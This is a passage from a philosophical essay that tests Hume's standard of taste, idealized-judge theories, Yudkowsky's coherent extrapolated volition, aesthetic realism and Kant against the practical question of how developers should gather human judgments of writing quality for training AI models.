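Shelley starts from Hume's definition of the standard as a rule or "at least, a decision". Hume never says which features the rules pick out, so Shelley thinks he fell back on critics because he was more confident about what makes a good critic than about what makes a good poem. Windsor instead thinks Hume turned to critics because a rule can show that a hand in a painting is too large, but someone has to weigh everything together to judge how good the painting is overall. In *Hume's Aesthetic Standard*, Galgut (2012) compares true judges to judges in common-law systems, who make law through their decisions as well as applying it. Windsor objects that this brings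 back the circularity, because if true judges make the rules, the rules can't be used to find the judges.

These readings don't explain why the verdict has to be joint. The obvious answer is that agreement among many critics is more reliable, but Shelley gives a more specific one. If one true judge sides with A against B, this may only reflect the judge's temperament. If a second, third and fourth also side with A, it becomes harder for B to claim that the difference is blameless. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume’s Standard of Taste* (2024) instead argues that the joint verdict sets the standard because it includes the judges' blameless differences, not because the judges converge.

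Suppose ten true judges study the two endings, and six prefer the plain one and four the ornate one. If a joint verdict requires agreement, they haven't reached one. On the 2024 reading, their joint verdict is that both endings are within the range that good judges can prefer. Hume's remark that a critic is wrong to approve only one style supports this reading, but his remark that in blameless cases "we seek in vain for a standard" counts against it. In practice the newer reading is more useful, because it still rules out a third ending that none of the ten could prefer.

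If Hume is right, a developer should first find judges by testing candidates for the five qualities and checking their verdicts against works that people have long admired. The judges should read each text more than once and explain what they noticed. Where they agree, the model should learn their verdict, even if most readers voted the other way. Where they still disagree after discussion, apparently because of temperament, the model should learn that both texts are good and choose between them to suit the reader. The developer could still use ordinary readers' votes to learn who likes what, but not to decide what is good.

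### Why someone else's pleasure should matter

The philosopher Jerrold Levinson argued in 2002 that the real problem with Hume's theory is not circularity but why anyone should care what good critics enjoy. A reader who is perfectly content with the ornate romances she loves, for example, may see no reason to care that people with the five qualities enjoy something else.

Levinson's answer starts from masterpieces, the works that have passed the test of time. Their long and wide appeal suggests that they can give people unusually rewarding experiences. A true judge can appreciate these works fully. If such a judge also enjoys another book, that is a good sign that it offers similar rewards. The contented reader presumably wants rewarding experiences too, so she has a reason to try what the judges recommend. The judges can also help her appreciate it since, as Hume observed, many people who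 would miss a fine stroke by themselves can enjoy it once someone points it out.

The argument is convincing when trying something takes little time, such as the five minutes needed to read another ending. It is less convincing for Milton, because learning to enjoy him may take years, and the judges' pleasure shows what people with trained tastes get out of him, not what this reader would get.

Training also has a drawback that Hume himself mentions: inferior work "gives pain" to someone used to the best. Suppose the reader now enjoys fifty romances a year at four points of pleasure each, for a total of 200. After her education she enjoys ten great novels at fifteen points each and can't bear romances any more, which leaves her with 150. Levinson could reply that the great novels are more worthwhile even if they give less total pleasure. But then "worthwhile" needs some measure other than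 enjoyment, and she can ask why she should accept the judges' measure over her own. So Levinson has given her a good reason to try the great novels, but a much weaker one to adopt the judges' taste. A model that followed his argument would write her the ornate ending she asked for, and perhaps also offer the plain one with a note on what to look for.

Levinson later considered people who do adopt the taste of ideal critics. If everyone tried to become an ideal critic and succeeded, they might all end up with the same taste and lose what was personal in their own. *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal* argues that Levinson's solutions to this problem fail, and that the problem may not be real.

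### Whose taste the critics have

Another objection is that the five qualities describe an educated European gentleman. Practice and comparison take books, leisure and schooling, which most people in Hume's Britain lacked. Hume wrote that the coarsest painting would fill "a peasant or Indian" with admiration, and he called the Quran a "wild and absurd performance". Windsor notes that nearly all of Hume's models of excellence come from the Western classical tradition, which is hard to reconcile with his talk of universal beauty.

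One of Hume's examples seems to have gone wrong in this way. Along with Ogilby and Milton, he offered John Bunyan and the essayist Joseph Addison as an obvious mismatch, comparing Bunyan to a pond and Addison to the ocean. Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* has since found readers all over the world, while few people except students now read Addison. Bunyan was a tinker, and by the test of time, the verdict that Hume thought no sensible person could dispute was probably a class prejudice.

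A defender can say that the mistake is wrong by Hume's own theory, since prejudice disqualifies a critic and, on Mason's reading, a true judge must be able to feel what the intended audience felt, whoever they were. It is also no argument against a skill that few people have had the chance to acquire it, and the remedy is to give more people that chance.

This is a fair answer to the complaint about access, but it doesn't settle which comparisons count. Someone who has read five hundred European novels and someone who has heard five hundred West African praise songs have both practised and compared, and they may find different things crude. Windsor suggests giving up the single standard and accepting many "worlds" of taste, each with its own admired works and its own idea of a good critic. But it is hard to decide where one world stops. If ornate fiction is a world of its own, admirers of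 plain prose can't overrule its critics, and the question of which ending is better disappears. A developer who hires critics has to draw these boundaries, and will probably draw them around the kinds of expert who are easy to recruit.

### Expert panels for hire

Companies that sell training data now assemble panels that look a lot like Hume's. Fast Company Middle East's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste* (2026) describes several. Surge AI, the firm that criticized Arena's voters, pays poets and other published writers to rate and comment on AI-written work. In the article's example, a poet gives a professional opinion on pairs of AI-written poems shown side by side. Taste Labs has raised $18.5 million to collect experts' judgments, beginning with design. Contra Labs recruits from a network of more than 1.7 million creative professionals, and its chief executive,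 Ben Huffman, says that those at the high end of their fields can earn around $50 to $250 an hour.

The firms and their customers choose the experts. Nick Heiner, who runs part of Surge's training work, told Fast Company Middle East that the result depends on the taste of the experts, "the data production lead" and the people who manage the experts. The company sets the hiring criteria, writes the instructions and decides whose choices get more weight. Staff at the AI lab that buys the data then make further choices. Some firms use their own employees as the experts. The design-software company Figma, for example, collects examples of "great" and "good" work from its designers, so its models presumably learn a house style.

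A published poet has had practice and has probably read widely. The other qualities of a good critic are harder to certify. Heiner describes arrangements in which experts review each other's work, and reviewers who do badly lose the role. That should catch carelessness, but someone also has to judge the reviewers. Kivy's regress therefore arises here too, though in practice it ends when a manager makes the final judgment.

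Hume's story of the key in the cask suggests a better test. A company could plant a contradiction or a clumsy repetition in a good story and see which experts notice. It could also test whether they can tell obscure passages by long-admired writers from weak imitations. These tests would identify people who notice things, but would be less good at showing whose feelings about what they notice should count.

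A panel poet who rates each pair only once is also giving the first impression that Hume distrusted. If the developer then fits one score to hundreds of poets' choices, that score averages away the differences of temperament that Hume called blameless, just as it would with ordinary voters. The poets' comments might preserve what each of them noticed, if the training uses them. Recruiting huge numbers of people doesn't obviously help either, because Hume thought true judges were rare in any age, and a network of 1.7 million people must have been chosen by a less demanding standard.

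Still, an expert panel is a reasonable attempt at what Hume proposed, and it would have caught the chatbot that answered a question about the time with bold type and emojis. Its verdicts deserve more weight than a crowd's to the extent that the experts can point to what the crowd missed. When they can't, a client is mostly buying the preferences of whoever did the hiring. (How far trained judges actually agree with one another is a question for experiments, which come later.)

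### A language model as a true judge

If good critics are rare and expensive, perhaps a language model could be one. The case for this rests on the qualities Hume lists. A large model has been trained on more poems, novels and reviews than anyone could read in a lifetime, from many countries and centuries, which looks like practice and comparison. It can pick up small patterns of rhythm and wording. It has no friends or rivals among the authors. And it has learned from a record of what people have admired, so its verdicts may reflect the long consensus that Hume relied on.

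Some of these advantages are doubtful. A model that has read a thousand essays in praise of Homer will praise Homer, and so would a student who had read the essays but not Homer. Hume thought a judge has to set reputation aside. So the test of time, which was supposed to identify good critics independently, can't show that a model is a good critic, because the answers were in its training data. A fairer test would compare the model's verdicts on new, unsigned work with the unpublished verdicts of careful human judges.

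The deeper objection is that Hume starts from feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks nobody can infer that a sonnet is beautiful from the fact that it has the same form as another beautiful sonnet. A reader has to read it and be pleased. Whether language models feel anything is an open question, but if they don't, they can't have the response that makes a judge's verdict worth collecting. Huffman makes a similar point to Fast Company Middle East, saying that models will never make anything truly tasteful because "they just don't have a pulse". Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, expects models with taste "very soon", arguing that one supposedly human quality after another has turned out to be a pattern models can learn.

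They may be talking about different abilities. Mason gives the example of a brand of liver treat that disgusts her, but that she can tell is excellent of its kind because she sees how much her dog enjoys it. She has real knowledge of the treats, but she argues that Hume requires more of a true judge, who must be moved by the work and not merely know that it moves others. A language model without feelings would be in Mason's position with every poem, though it might predict what true judges would enjoy better than any single judge could.

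For most purposes a developer needs only a prediction of the critics' verdict. A model can be useful for this without feeling anything, as a thermometer is. If it matched the joint verdict of good critics on thousands of unfamiliar stories, it would be unreasonable to refuse its help in grading the next thousand. But the model would only measure the standard that the judges set. When readers first meet a form that nobody has tried before, Hume's standard consists of the judges' feelings about it. The model can only extrapolate from older feelings about older works, so if its prediction differs from the judges' verdict, the model has to be corrected. Someone therefore has to keep asking for the judgments of people who have read the work themselves and haven't first looked up the model's prediction.

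## What people would like if they were better placed to judge

Good critics are rare, and even Hume's two wine tasters each missed a flavour. Some philosophers therefore still hold that judges set the standard, but don't require the judges to exist. On this view, what makes a work good is how people would respond to it if they were better placed to judge, for example if they had read more, weren't tired, or had given the work a second look. Such a hypothetical person is an idealized judge.

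Ordinary advice often relies on the same idea. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of someone who would love pineapple but has no desire to try it. Eating some would be good for her, seemingly because she would want it if she knew the taste. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill used this idea to compare pleasures. Bentham had measured pleasures by their amount, but Mill held that the better of two pleasures is the one that people who know both prefer.

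### The general form

Theories of this kind have the same structure:

> A thing is good if and only if judges of kind J would respond to it with R under conditions C, and it is good because they would.

The word "because" in the formula commits an idealizing theory to the claim that a perfect critic's response is what makes good novels good. The first half of the formula could be true without this. If she likes all the good novels and no others because she can detect whatever makes them good, they would have been good without her.

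Three well-known theories from moral philosophy fill in the letters differently. Roderick Firth proposed an "ideal observer" in 1952 to explain what makes acts right. Peter Railton wrote in 1986 about what is good for a particular person, and David Lewis in 1989 about value in general.

| Theory | Judge (J) | Response (R) | Conditions (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firth | An imaginary observer with no stake in the matter | Approval | Knowledge of every non-moral fact, and the power to imagine all of them vividly |
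| Railton | The person whose good is in question | Wanting her actual self to want the thing | Full, vivid information about herself and her situation, and no errors of reasoning |
| Lewis | The speaker and people like her | Wanting to want the thing | The fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it |

Firth admitted that his observer sounded partly like God. None of the three was mainly concerned with art, but Kawall's *Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* (2001) extended the approach to aesthetic qualities.

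The choice of judge determines what a system should learn about the two endings. On Firth's theory there is one verdict for everybody, while on Railton's there could be a different one for each reader. Lewis's theory falls somewhere in between, depending on how alike the readers are. Railton's theory also offers an answer to Levinson's problem of why anyone should care what good critics enjoy, because its judge is an improved version of the reader herself.

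### An AI that works out what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an idealized response as the goal for a future AI far more capable than people. He starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would ask for if he knew where the diamond was, which is box B. The Arena voter who preferred the wrong cake-pan advice was in Fred's position.

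Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act on the volition of humanity as a whole, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they would like to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would model people's minds to predict how their wishes would change, without having to put anyone through the changes.

He describes three ways such a prediction can be shaky, and all of them apply to readers. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as she is now. If a reader would switch her vote as soon as someone pointed out a contradiction in the ornate ending, the distance is short. If she would switch after five years of reading, it is longer, and if she would end up loving what now looks to her like gibberish, it is very long. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when her later taste depends on which novels she happens to pick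 up. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when she would complain about whichever ending she got.

People's extrapolated wishes may also conflict. Yudkowsky didn't want to settle such conflicts by majority vote, because a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. He thought the AI should leave the options open where wishes diverge unpredictably, and should need much more agreement to steer people towards something than to keep them away from something.

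In one of his examples, there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. That is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake.

Under this rule, the AI should not promote either ending if the hundred readers would still be split after long reflection. The rule also counts against the standard training method, which can turn a 55–45 vote into a model that writes the plain ending 98% of the time. Such a model nearly eliminates the ornate style, which readers might later miss.

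In a passage he added before publishing the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that people's extrapolated wishes should be able to replace these rules altogether. He also began with one volition for everybody, because he thought a collective could decide to leave choices to individuals, but a system built on separate individuals couldn't move choices to a collective. This is a serious argument about the basic rules of a society, but it has little force for short stories, because two readers can have different endings without getting in each other's way.

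He also warned against using the idea in everyday life. He thought people are too fond of interfering with others "for their own good", so a friend should extrapolate someone's wishes only as far as that person would readily agree. A company would break this rule if it gave readers an ending they object to now because they would love it after five years of study.

### Why improve the judges at all?

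The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 what justifies the improvements. He compares a judge to a watch, in an argument that Sobel sets out before replying to it. It makes sense to put a new battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a reading on a dying battery would be as correct as any other. Similarly, if readers' responses make an ending good, it is hard to see what is wrong with the responses of tired readers. Anyone who wants to correct them seems to assume that the ending is good or bad regardless of how readers respond.

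One defense of idealizing is that it gives more believable results, since people often want things that turn out to be bad for them. Enoch objected that this looks like adjusting the theory to fit verdicts the theorist had already accepted on other grounds. People also trust informed preferences more than uninformed ones, but Enoch thought they do so because they believe, perhaps wrongly, in an independent truth about value. He conceded that his argument doesn't apply to philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel points out that many of the leading idealizers were doing that.

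Sobel's own reply is based on a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester has her cleanse her palate between flavours, makes sure she is equally hungry each time, and varies the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't count against whichever flavour comes first. The tester can do this without believing that some flavour is really the best. The fact the test is meant to get right is what each flavour is like for her to eat. If she rejects vanilla because it tasted of toothpaste, she isn't responding to what vanilla itself is like.

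This seems a good answer for modest improvements. A reader who skimmed the ornate ending voted on a vague impression of it, so it makes sense to give her more time, a second reading and perhaps a note on an allusion she missed. Five years of reading novels would also help her see the ending accurately, but it would change her as a person. Yudkowsky's condition that people be more as they wish they were requires such a change, so it needs a different defence, such as that many people want to change. Enoch rejected Sobel's reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

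The philosopher Donald Hubin thinks that only a person's actual basic desires matter, not those of a hypothetical person, and that information shows her how to satisfy the desires she has. If a reader wants a moving story and picks an ending that doesn't move her, she has chosen the wrong means to what she wants, as Fred did with his boxes. This view easily explains the cake pan case. It is less helpful when two endings are moving in different ways and the reader has no settled desire for one way over the other, which is when a developer most needs guidance.

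### A listener with two musical traditions

Sobel defends idealizing against Enoch, but he had earlier raised one of the main objections to it. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he argued that it is unworkable to define a person's good by what she would prefer if she knew everything about her options. In one of his examples, a fully informed judge would have to know what each possible first kiss would be like, but after the first few, she could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone.

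Suppose Clara is going to spend ten years listening to European symphonies and ten years listening to North Indian ragas. If she starts with symphonies, she learns to follow music by its changes of harmony, and ragas, which unfold over a constant drone, later seem static to her. If she starts with ragas, she learns to listen for slides between notes and fine shades of pitch, and an orchestra later seems loud and blunt. After twenty years she has heard the same recordings in either case, but she loves the tradition she learned first. The question of what Clara would prefer if she knew both traditions therefore has two answers.

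*Against utilitarianism*, by the blogger Gwern, describes ways around this kind of problem that Sobel considered. A "serial" judge has the experiences one after another, so the earlier ones affect the later ones. An "amnesia" judge forgets each experience before the next, so Clara could come to both traditions fresh. But she would form a separate judgment in each period, and the two might conflict. If she got all her memories back at the end, she would be a third listener, whose preference might match neither of the earlier ones.

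Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the problem is the idea of a single fully informed point of view. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she contrasts choosing an ice cream with choosing a way of life. Someone who picks licorice over peach keeps the tastes she had before. But someone choosing between a life spent attending closely to other people's feelings and one of "resolute obtuseness" is also deciding which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

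This is also a problem for Hume, at least on Mason's reading, on which a true judge is a "cultural chameleon" who can feel what any audience feels. Such a judge could love a symphony as a devoted concertgoer does, and a raga as a lifelong student of ragas does. It isn't clear whose feelings she would use to compare them.

Rosati's other objection raises Levinson's problem again. Even if a fully informed adviser is possible, she may care about things that the actual person doesn't. In Norlin's example, a woman who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to. A reader who loves ornate romances could likewise say that she has no reason to read what the austere person she might have become would want her to read.

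Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that a fully informed adviser is difficult to imagine, not that one is impossible. Her objections apply to theories that require all the information there is, but a theory could instead appeal to what a person would want if she knew as much as she is capable of knowing. Similarly, Gwern says Sobel's argument assumes that the judge must never err, which is more than anyone asks of other ways of deciding. Gwern also describes a bolder reply by Anton Tupa, who argued that a judge can assess a life accurately from knowledge about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it. This seems less plausible for music, where the listener's own response is supposed to be what counts.

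Lower standards help with the two endings, because anyone can read both in ten minutes and reading one probably does little to spoil the other. Lower standards don't help with Clara, because the problem in her case is that there could be two informed judges, rather than none. Both versions of her are possible people who know as much as she could ever know.

### Too many ways to improve a person

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was drawn to the idealizing view, argues more generally that there are many procedures for improving a person, that they may lead to very different values, and that the view doesn't determine which one is right.

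In one thought experiment, full information turns a person into a being with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, and can't explain why in terms the original person would understand. It says that creating a field of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The being might have seen something precious that the person can't see, or it might just have become alien to them. A more ordinary example is a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about it has to decide whether her idealized self has read it.

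Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the procedure. The first is to use the same one for everybody, such as giving each person full information. But information alone doesn't settle how a person should resolve a conflict between two things she values, or whether she should trust her calm moods over her passionate ones. The second is to use her present views about how to reflect, but those may conflict or be wrong. The third is to use the views she would have after reflection. This is circular, and it rules out very little, because people who have been thoroughly brainwashed may well approve of the brainwashing.

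Wide reading seems the natural way to make people better judges of writing, but someone has to choose what they read. Readers who start with Hemingway may learn to find an ornate ending overdone, while readers who start with Nabokov may learn to find a plain one thin. Both groups would probably say they had been educated. A developer who trained a model on what people would like "after wide reading" would influence the result by choosing the books.

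Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves are better treated as advisers than as authorities. A person can find out what various improved versions of herself would want, but she still has to decide how much to defer to them. An AI that took this approach might tell a reader that she would probably prefer the plain ending if she read more short fiction, and then write whichever ending she asked for.

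### Ideal critics with different tastes

The American philosopher Alan Goldman argued in the 1990s that critics would still disagree even if all these difficulties were solved and every critic had the relevant knowledge, experience and freedom from bias. One ideal critic may find a passage lush and another may find it overwritten, without either having missed anything. If the responses of ideal critics in general determined the facts, the passage would both have and lack the same merit. Goldman therefore held that such a passage is good relative to ideal critics who share one kind of taste and not good relative to those who share another.

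If Goldman is right, people can still make mistakes. A reader who votes for the ornate ending is wrong if ideal critics with her kind of taste would reject it. A learning system would have to work out which type each reader belongs to and what the ideal critics of that type would say. Working out a reader's type is harder than sorting people by their votes, since two readers of the same type may vote differently only because one was in a hurry. Some people may not belong to a type yet. Clara could become either of two ideal listeners, so her present taste can't determine which of them should judge for her.

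It is also unclear how many types to allow. If every disagreement between ideal critics creates a new type, each type may have only one member. People could still be mistaken about what their own ideal selves would like, but they could not appeal to a shared standard.

The best reply to both Carlsmith and Goldman is that idealized judges don't have to agree about everything. Carlsmith himself doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, however much they differed otherwise. In a comment on Gwern's outline, torekp suggests that two lives are incomparable if some informed versions of a person would recommend one and some the other. The same rule works for stories. One story is better than another if every type of ideal reader prefers it, and if the types disagree, neither is better.

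For example, suppose there are three types of ideal reader and four candidate endings: the plain one, the ornate one, a version of the ornate one with muddled sea imagery, and a page from a washing-machine manual.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Plain | Ornate | Muddled | Manual |
| Type 2 | Ornate | Plain | Muddled | Manual |
| Type 3 | Ornate | Muddled | Plain | Manual |

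All three types rank the ornate ending above the muddled one and the manual last. That settles four of the six comparisons. The plain ending is neither better nor worse than the ornate or the muddled one. A developer could train the model on the four settled comparisons and let each reader's taste decide the other two.

The weakness of this rule is that the more types there are, the less often they all agree. If each of ten types independently has a 90% chance of preferring one story to another, all ten will prefer it only about 35% of the time. Requiring only nine of the ten raises the figure to 74%, but then someone has to choose the threshold and decide which types count, much as someone has to choose a voting rule for actual readers. Still, a partial ranking, like Hume's standard, can separate the clear cases from the close ones.

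### What a developer could do in practice

Developers can't consult an idealized judge, but they can bring actual people a little closer to being one. Sobel's ice-cream test is a good model. Readers could see the endings in random order, without the author's name, when they aren't tired. They could read each one twice, see several other endings for comparison, and vote again after a few weeks.

Suppose the hundred readers vote 55 to 45 for the plain ending, spend a month reading twenty stories in various styles, and then vote again. Twelve switch from plain to ornate and four switch the other way, so the ornate ending now leads 53 to 47. This is weak evidence that the reading changed their preferences, because a fair coin tossed 16 times splits at least as unevenly as 12 to 4 about 8% of the time. A larger experiment would also need a second group who wait a month without the extra reading,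 since some people change their votes for no particular reason.

The same experiment could test for Clara's problem. Half the readers would get the plainly written stories first, and the other half the ornate ones. If both halves ended up with the same preference, the order probably didn't matter much, and "what readers prefer after wide reading" would be a sensible target. If each half ended up favouring the style it read first, the developer would have found two reflective preferences, with no neutral way to choose between them.

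Discussion could help too, since a critic can point out things that readers missed, but a good speaker can also talk people into either view. Carlsmith considers a test that treats persuasion as suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. A developer could apply it by having a critic argue for the ornate ending to one group and for the plain one to another. If the critic wins over equal numbers in both groups, the new votes reflect the critic's persuasiveness more than the merits of the endings. Carlsmith notes that the test isn't perfect, because people who love their home towns would have loved other towns if they had grown up there, and this doesn't seem to discredit their love.

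Because a month of reading takes far more effort than a click, a developer could collect second votes from only a few hundred people and train a model to predict, from a text and a reader's first vote, how that reader's opinion would change. This would be Yudkowsky's extrapolation on a small scale, and the developer could check it by comparing the predictions with the votes of new readers who had done the reading. Predictions about what people would like after twenty years of study, or as the people they wish they were, would be almost impossible to check in this way, so the developer might never find out if they were wrong.

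## Beauty as a fact about the work, and Kant's claim on everyone's agreement

Enoch compared a judge to a watch, which is worth repairing because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Aesthetic realists likewise think a story's ending is graceful or muddled whatever anyone thinks of it, and that readers are better or worse at noticing. Simoniti's example is Knut, a polar bear cub. For a realist, Knut's cuteness belongs to him as much as his weight does, and people's delight is a response to it. Simoniti adds that philosophers have mostly dismissed realism and asked instead how some verdicts could be correct without it.

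Still, realism fits the way critics work. When a critic points out that the sea imagery in an ending is muddled, a reader who looks again and agrees will probably say he had missed the muddle, not that his feelings have changed. A listener who first hears a fugue as a tangle of notes may later hear four separate voices and will think they were there all along.

In *Aesthetic Judgment* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003), the philosopher Nick Zangwill finds three commitments in ordinary talk about beauty. People treat some verdicts as correct and others as mistaken. They don't think judging something beautiful makes it so, since most of them believe their taste was worse when they were younger. And they think a beautiful thing is beautiful because of its other features, so if one ending is graceful and another isn't, the two must differ in some other way.

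Zangwill also answers people who deny, out of tolerance, that verdicts of taste can be correct. He argues that if no judgment is better than any other, nobody can be wrong, including the people who hold this view, so only someone who believes in right and wrong answers can admit a mistake. This is a fair point about modesty, but it doesn't show that right and wrong answers exist.

### Sibley's comparison with colour

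The British philosopher Frank Sibley gave an influential account of how such answers could exist without proofs. In *Aesthetic and Non-Aesthetic* (1965, reprinted in 2001), he distinguished plain descriptions, such as that a sentence is long, from aesthetic judgments, such as that it is delicate, and from verdicts on how good a work is. His examples of aesthetic terms include "unified", "serene", "trite" and "sentimental". He argued that no rule or mechanical test can establish that such a term applies.

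In "Objectivity and Aesthetics" (1968), Sibley pointed out that people don't prove by argument that a tomato is red either. They look, and the matter rests on agreement among those who see well. These are the people who can tell more things apart, and they needn't be the majority. Suppose 70 people in a village of 100 couldn't distinguish red from green. The other 30 could each sort the same berries into the same two piles, day after day and without consulting one another, while the 70 saw no difference. The 30 would be right about the berries even though a vote would go against them.

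Sibley thought agreement about art takes longer because it requires experience, attention, and sometimes more than one generation. He therefore expected a core of settled cases surrounded by many disputed ones.

The comparison is helpful, but it has limits. Many philosophers think colour itself is response-dependent, so a follower of Hume could accept everything Sibley says about tomatoes. The village also has only one group that sees more than the rest. In music, lovers of symphonies and lovers of ragas may each hear distinctions the other group misses, in which case counting distinctions won't settle whose judgment to trust.

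### The kind of work it is

The American philosopher Kendall Walton argued in 1970 that nobody can discover all of a work's aesthetic qualities by examining the work alone. He imagined a society that has no painting but makes "guernicas", which share the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but are moulded like relief maps. Picasso's canvas would look to these people like a perfectly flat guernica. Walton expected them to find it "cold, stark, lifeless", while other viewers find it violent and disturbing (quoted in Futility Closet, *Modes of Expression*, 2020).

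Walton explains the difference by what each group takes for granted. Flatness is "standard" for paintings, so people used to paintings ignore it and respond to the shapes, which vary from one painting to the next. For guernicas the shapes are standard and the relief varies, so people used to guernicas notice the flatness.

Walton concludes that the picture is violent, and not just violent for one group and lifeless for the other, because seeing it as a painting is correct. Four things count towards a category being correct: the work has few features that are out of place in it, the work is better when seen that way, the artist meant people to see it that way, and the artist's society recognized the category. *Aesthetic Properties* (2020) restates his view that a work has the aesthetic properties people perceive in it when they perceive it correctly. They don't usually need to study its history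 first, because seeing many paintings trains them to see the next one as a painting. But the circumstances in which a work was made help determine which qualities it has. This has no parallel in ordinary sight, where good light helps a person see a mountain goat but has no effect on whether the goat is there.

Walton is willing to extend this to literature, where someone may read a text as a detective story or as written in Hemingway's style. The ornate ending may seem overdone to readers who take the story as spare realism but restrained to those who take it as Gothic romance. If the story is realist, those who read it as Gothic romance have misread it.

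It is less clear what settles a story's correct category when a machine writes it. In a 2025 paper on AI-generated images, Savcic argues that they lack the facts about origin that settle a work's correct category, so people can't evaluate them as they do human art. For commissioned stories, the request provides a partial answer, because the person who made it usually had some kind of story in mind. A developer should therefore show raters the request along with the two endings.

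The Aesthetics Today blog post *Are there correct categories for perception of art?* (2014) calls it a fallacy to expect objectivity from correct categories. "Fallacy" seems too strong, but Walton's four considerations can conflict, as when a play works better as a farce than as the tragedy its author intended. One of the four, which category makes the work better, itself requires a judgment of taste.

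### Competent critics who go on disagreeing

Goldman's two ideal critics, who disagree about whether a passage is lush or overwritten, are a problem for realists. If there is a fact about the passage, at least one critic is wrong, but neither has overlooked anything. Surveyors who disagree about a mountain can expect better instruments to bring them together, but critics have argued about Wagner since the nineteenth century even though many on both sides have known the scores extremely well.

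Realists can explain away some of this disagreement. The critics may be placing the passage in different categories and so answering different questions. They may also agree that it is dense and slow, and differ only in their verdicts. Zangwill accepts that there may be no right answer when people compare two very different things, so a realist can hold that the muddled ending is worse than the ornate one without ranking the ornate one against the plain one.

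Some disputes will survive all this, and the realist then has to say that one critic can't perceive what the other can. That could be true, since, as Zangwill notes, realism doesn't require every beauty to be available to everyone. But if the only evidence that a critic can't perceive something is that they disagree, they can make the same accusation against the other critic. Lasting disagreement suggests that aesthetic facts, if there are any, settle far fewer comparisons than critics argue about, though it doesn't refute realism.

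### Explaining responses without aesthetic facts

The other main argument against realism is that nobody needs aesthetic facts to explain why people respond as they do. The philosopher Gilbert Harman gave a well-known version of this argument about morality in 1977. A physicist who sees a trail in a cloud chamber explains it by saying that a particle passed through, and without the particle there would probably have been no trail. But the words on the page, a reader's upbringing and her nervous system seem to fully explain her pleasure in an ending. A reward model can predict votes without anyone assuming that any ending is good.

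A realist can reply that an ending's qualities aren't something extra beyond its words. A chair is sturdy because of its wood and joints, but its sturdiness still explains why it has lasted. Similarly, a thousand muddled passages may have no words in common, but the fact that they're muddled still explains why they all lose their readers.

This reply works for "muddled" and perhaps for "unified", but less well for "good". If an ending is muddled, that helps explain why readers dislike it. Calling it bad adds that they are *right* to dislike it, which doesn't seem to explain anything further about what they do. Zangwill grants that realism can look extravagant, but argues that it is hard to see where else an aesthetic "ought" could come from. The obvious alternative is that there is no such "ought", but Immanuel Kant thought he could keep the "ought" without placing beauty in the object.

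### Kant: a feeling that demands agreement

Kant, in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), agreed with Hume that a judgment of taste rests on pleasure. Someone who says Canary wine is pleasant will readily accept the correction that it is pleasant to him. But Kant thought it laughable to say a poem is beautiful *for me*, because anyone who calls it beautiful is judging for everyone and faults those who disagree.

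Yet no proof can back up this claim on everyone's agreement. If Kant doesn't find a poem beautiful, its author may quote famous critics and show that every line obeys their rules. Kant will refuse to listen, and assume that the rules are false or don't apply here. A hundred admirers can't prove him wrong either, though they may give him reason to look again. He also held that a judgment of taste concerns one thing at a time. "This rose is beautiful" is such a judgment, while "roses in general are beautiful" generalizes from many of them.

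Kant tries to justify this demand for agreement, which nobody can back with proof, by examining the pleasure itself. The pleasure is "disinterested", meaning that it doesn't depend on wanting the thing to exist. Someone asked whether a palace is beautiful may reply that the rich built it with the sweat of the poor, or that he would be content with a hut. Both replies may be true, but neither answers the question. Kant reasons that if a person's pleasure has nothing to do with her own wants, she can't trace it to anything private, so she must believe it rests on something everyone shares.

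That step needs more support, because a pleasure can be free of desire and still depend on someone's upbringing or the sharpness of her hearing. The support has to come from Kant's account of what causes the pleasure. He thinks perceiving any object takes imagination, which gathers what the senses deliver, and understanding, which brings it under a concept such as "green" or "square". When a person perceives something beautiful, the two fit together without any particular concept directing them. Kant calls this their free play, and the person feels it as pleasure. Some commentators compare it to looking at an abstract painting, where the viewer relates the shapes to one another and senses an order she can't name.

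Kant then argues that people can share knowledge only if their minds work alike in this respect. Everyone who can know that a thing is green and square has the same two abilities and can bring them into accord. Since pleasure in beauty comes from this accord alone, a person who feels it may ask everyone else to feel it too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* presents the most serious objection as a dilemma. If free play occurs whenever someone perceives something, then everything is beautiful. If free play requires more than perception, then two people who can both recognize a green square may still differ in that further requirement, and neither can demand that the other share their pleasure. Henry Allison replies that Kant only meant to show that such demands can be legitimate in general, not that any particular one is. Other scholars find this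 inadequate because people make the demand about particular poems. Allison's reply also wouldn't help anyone learn which of two endings to prefer.

### Why the demand is not a prediction

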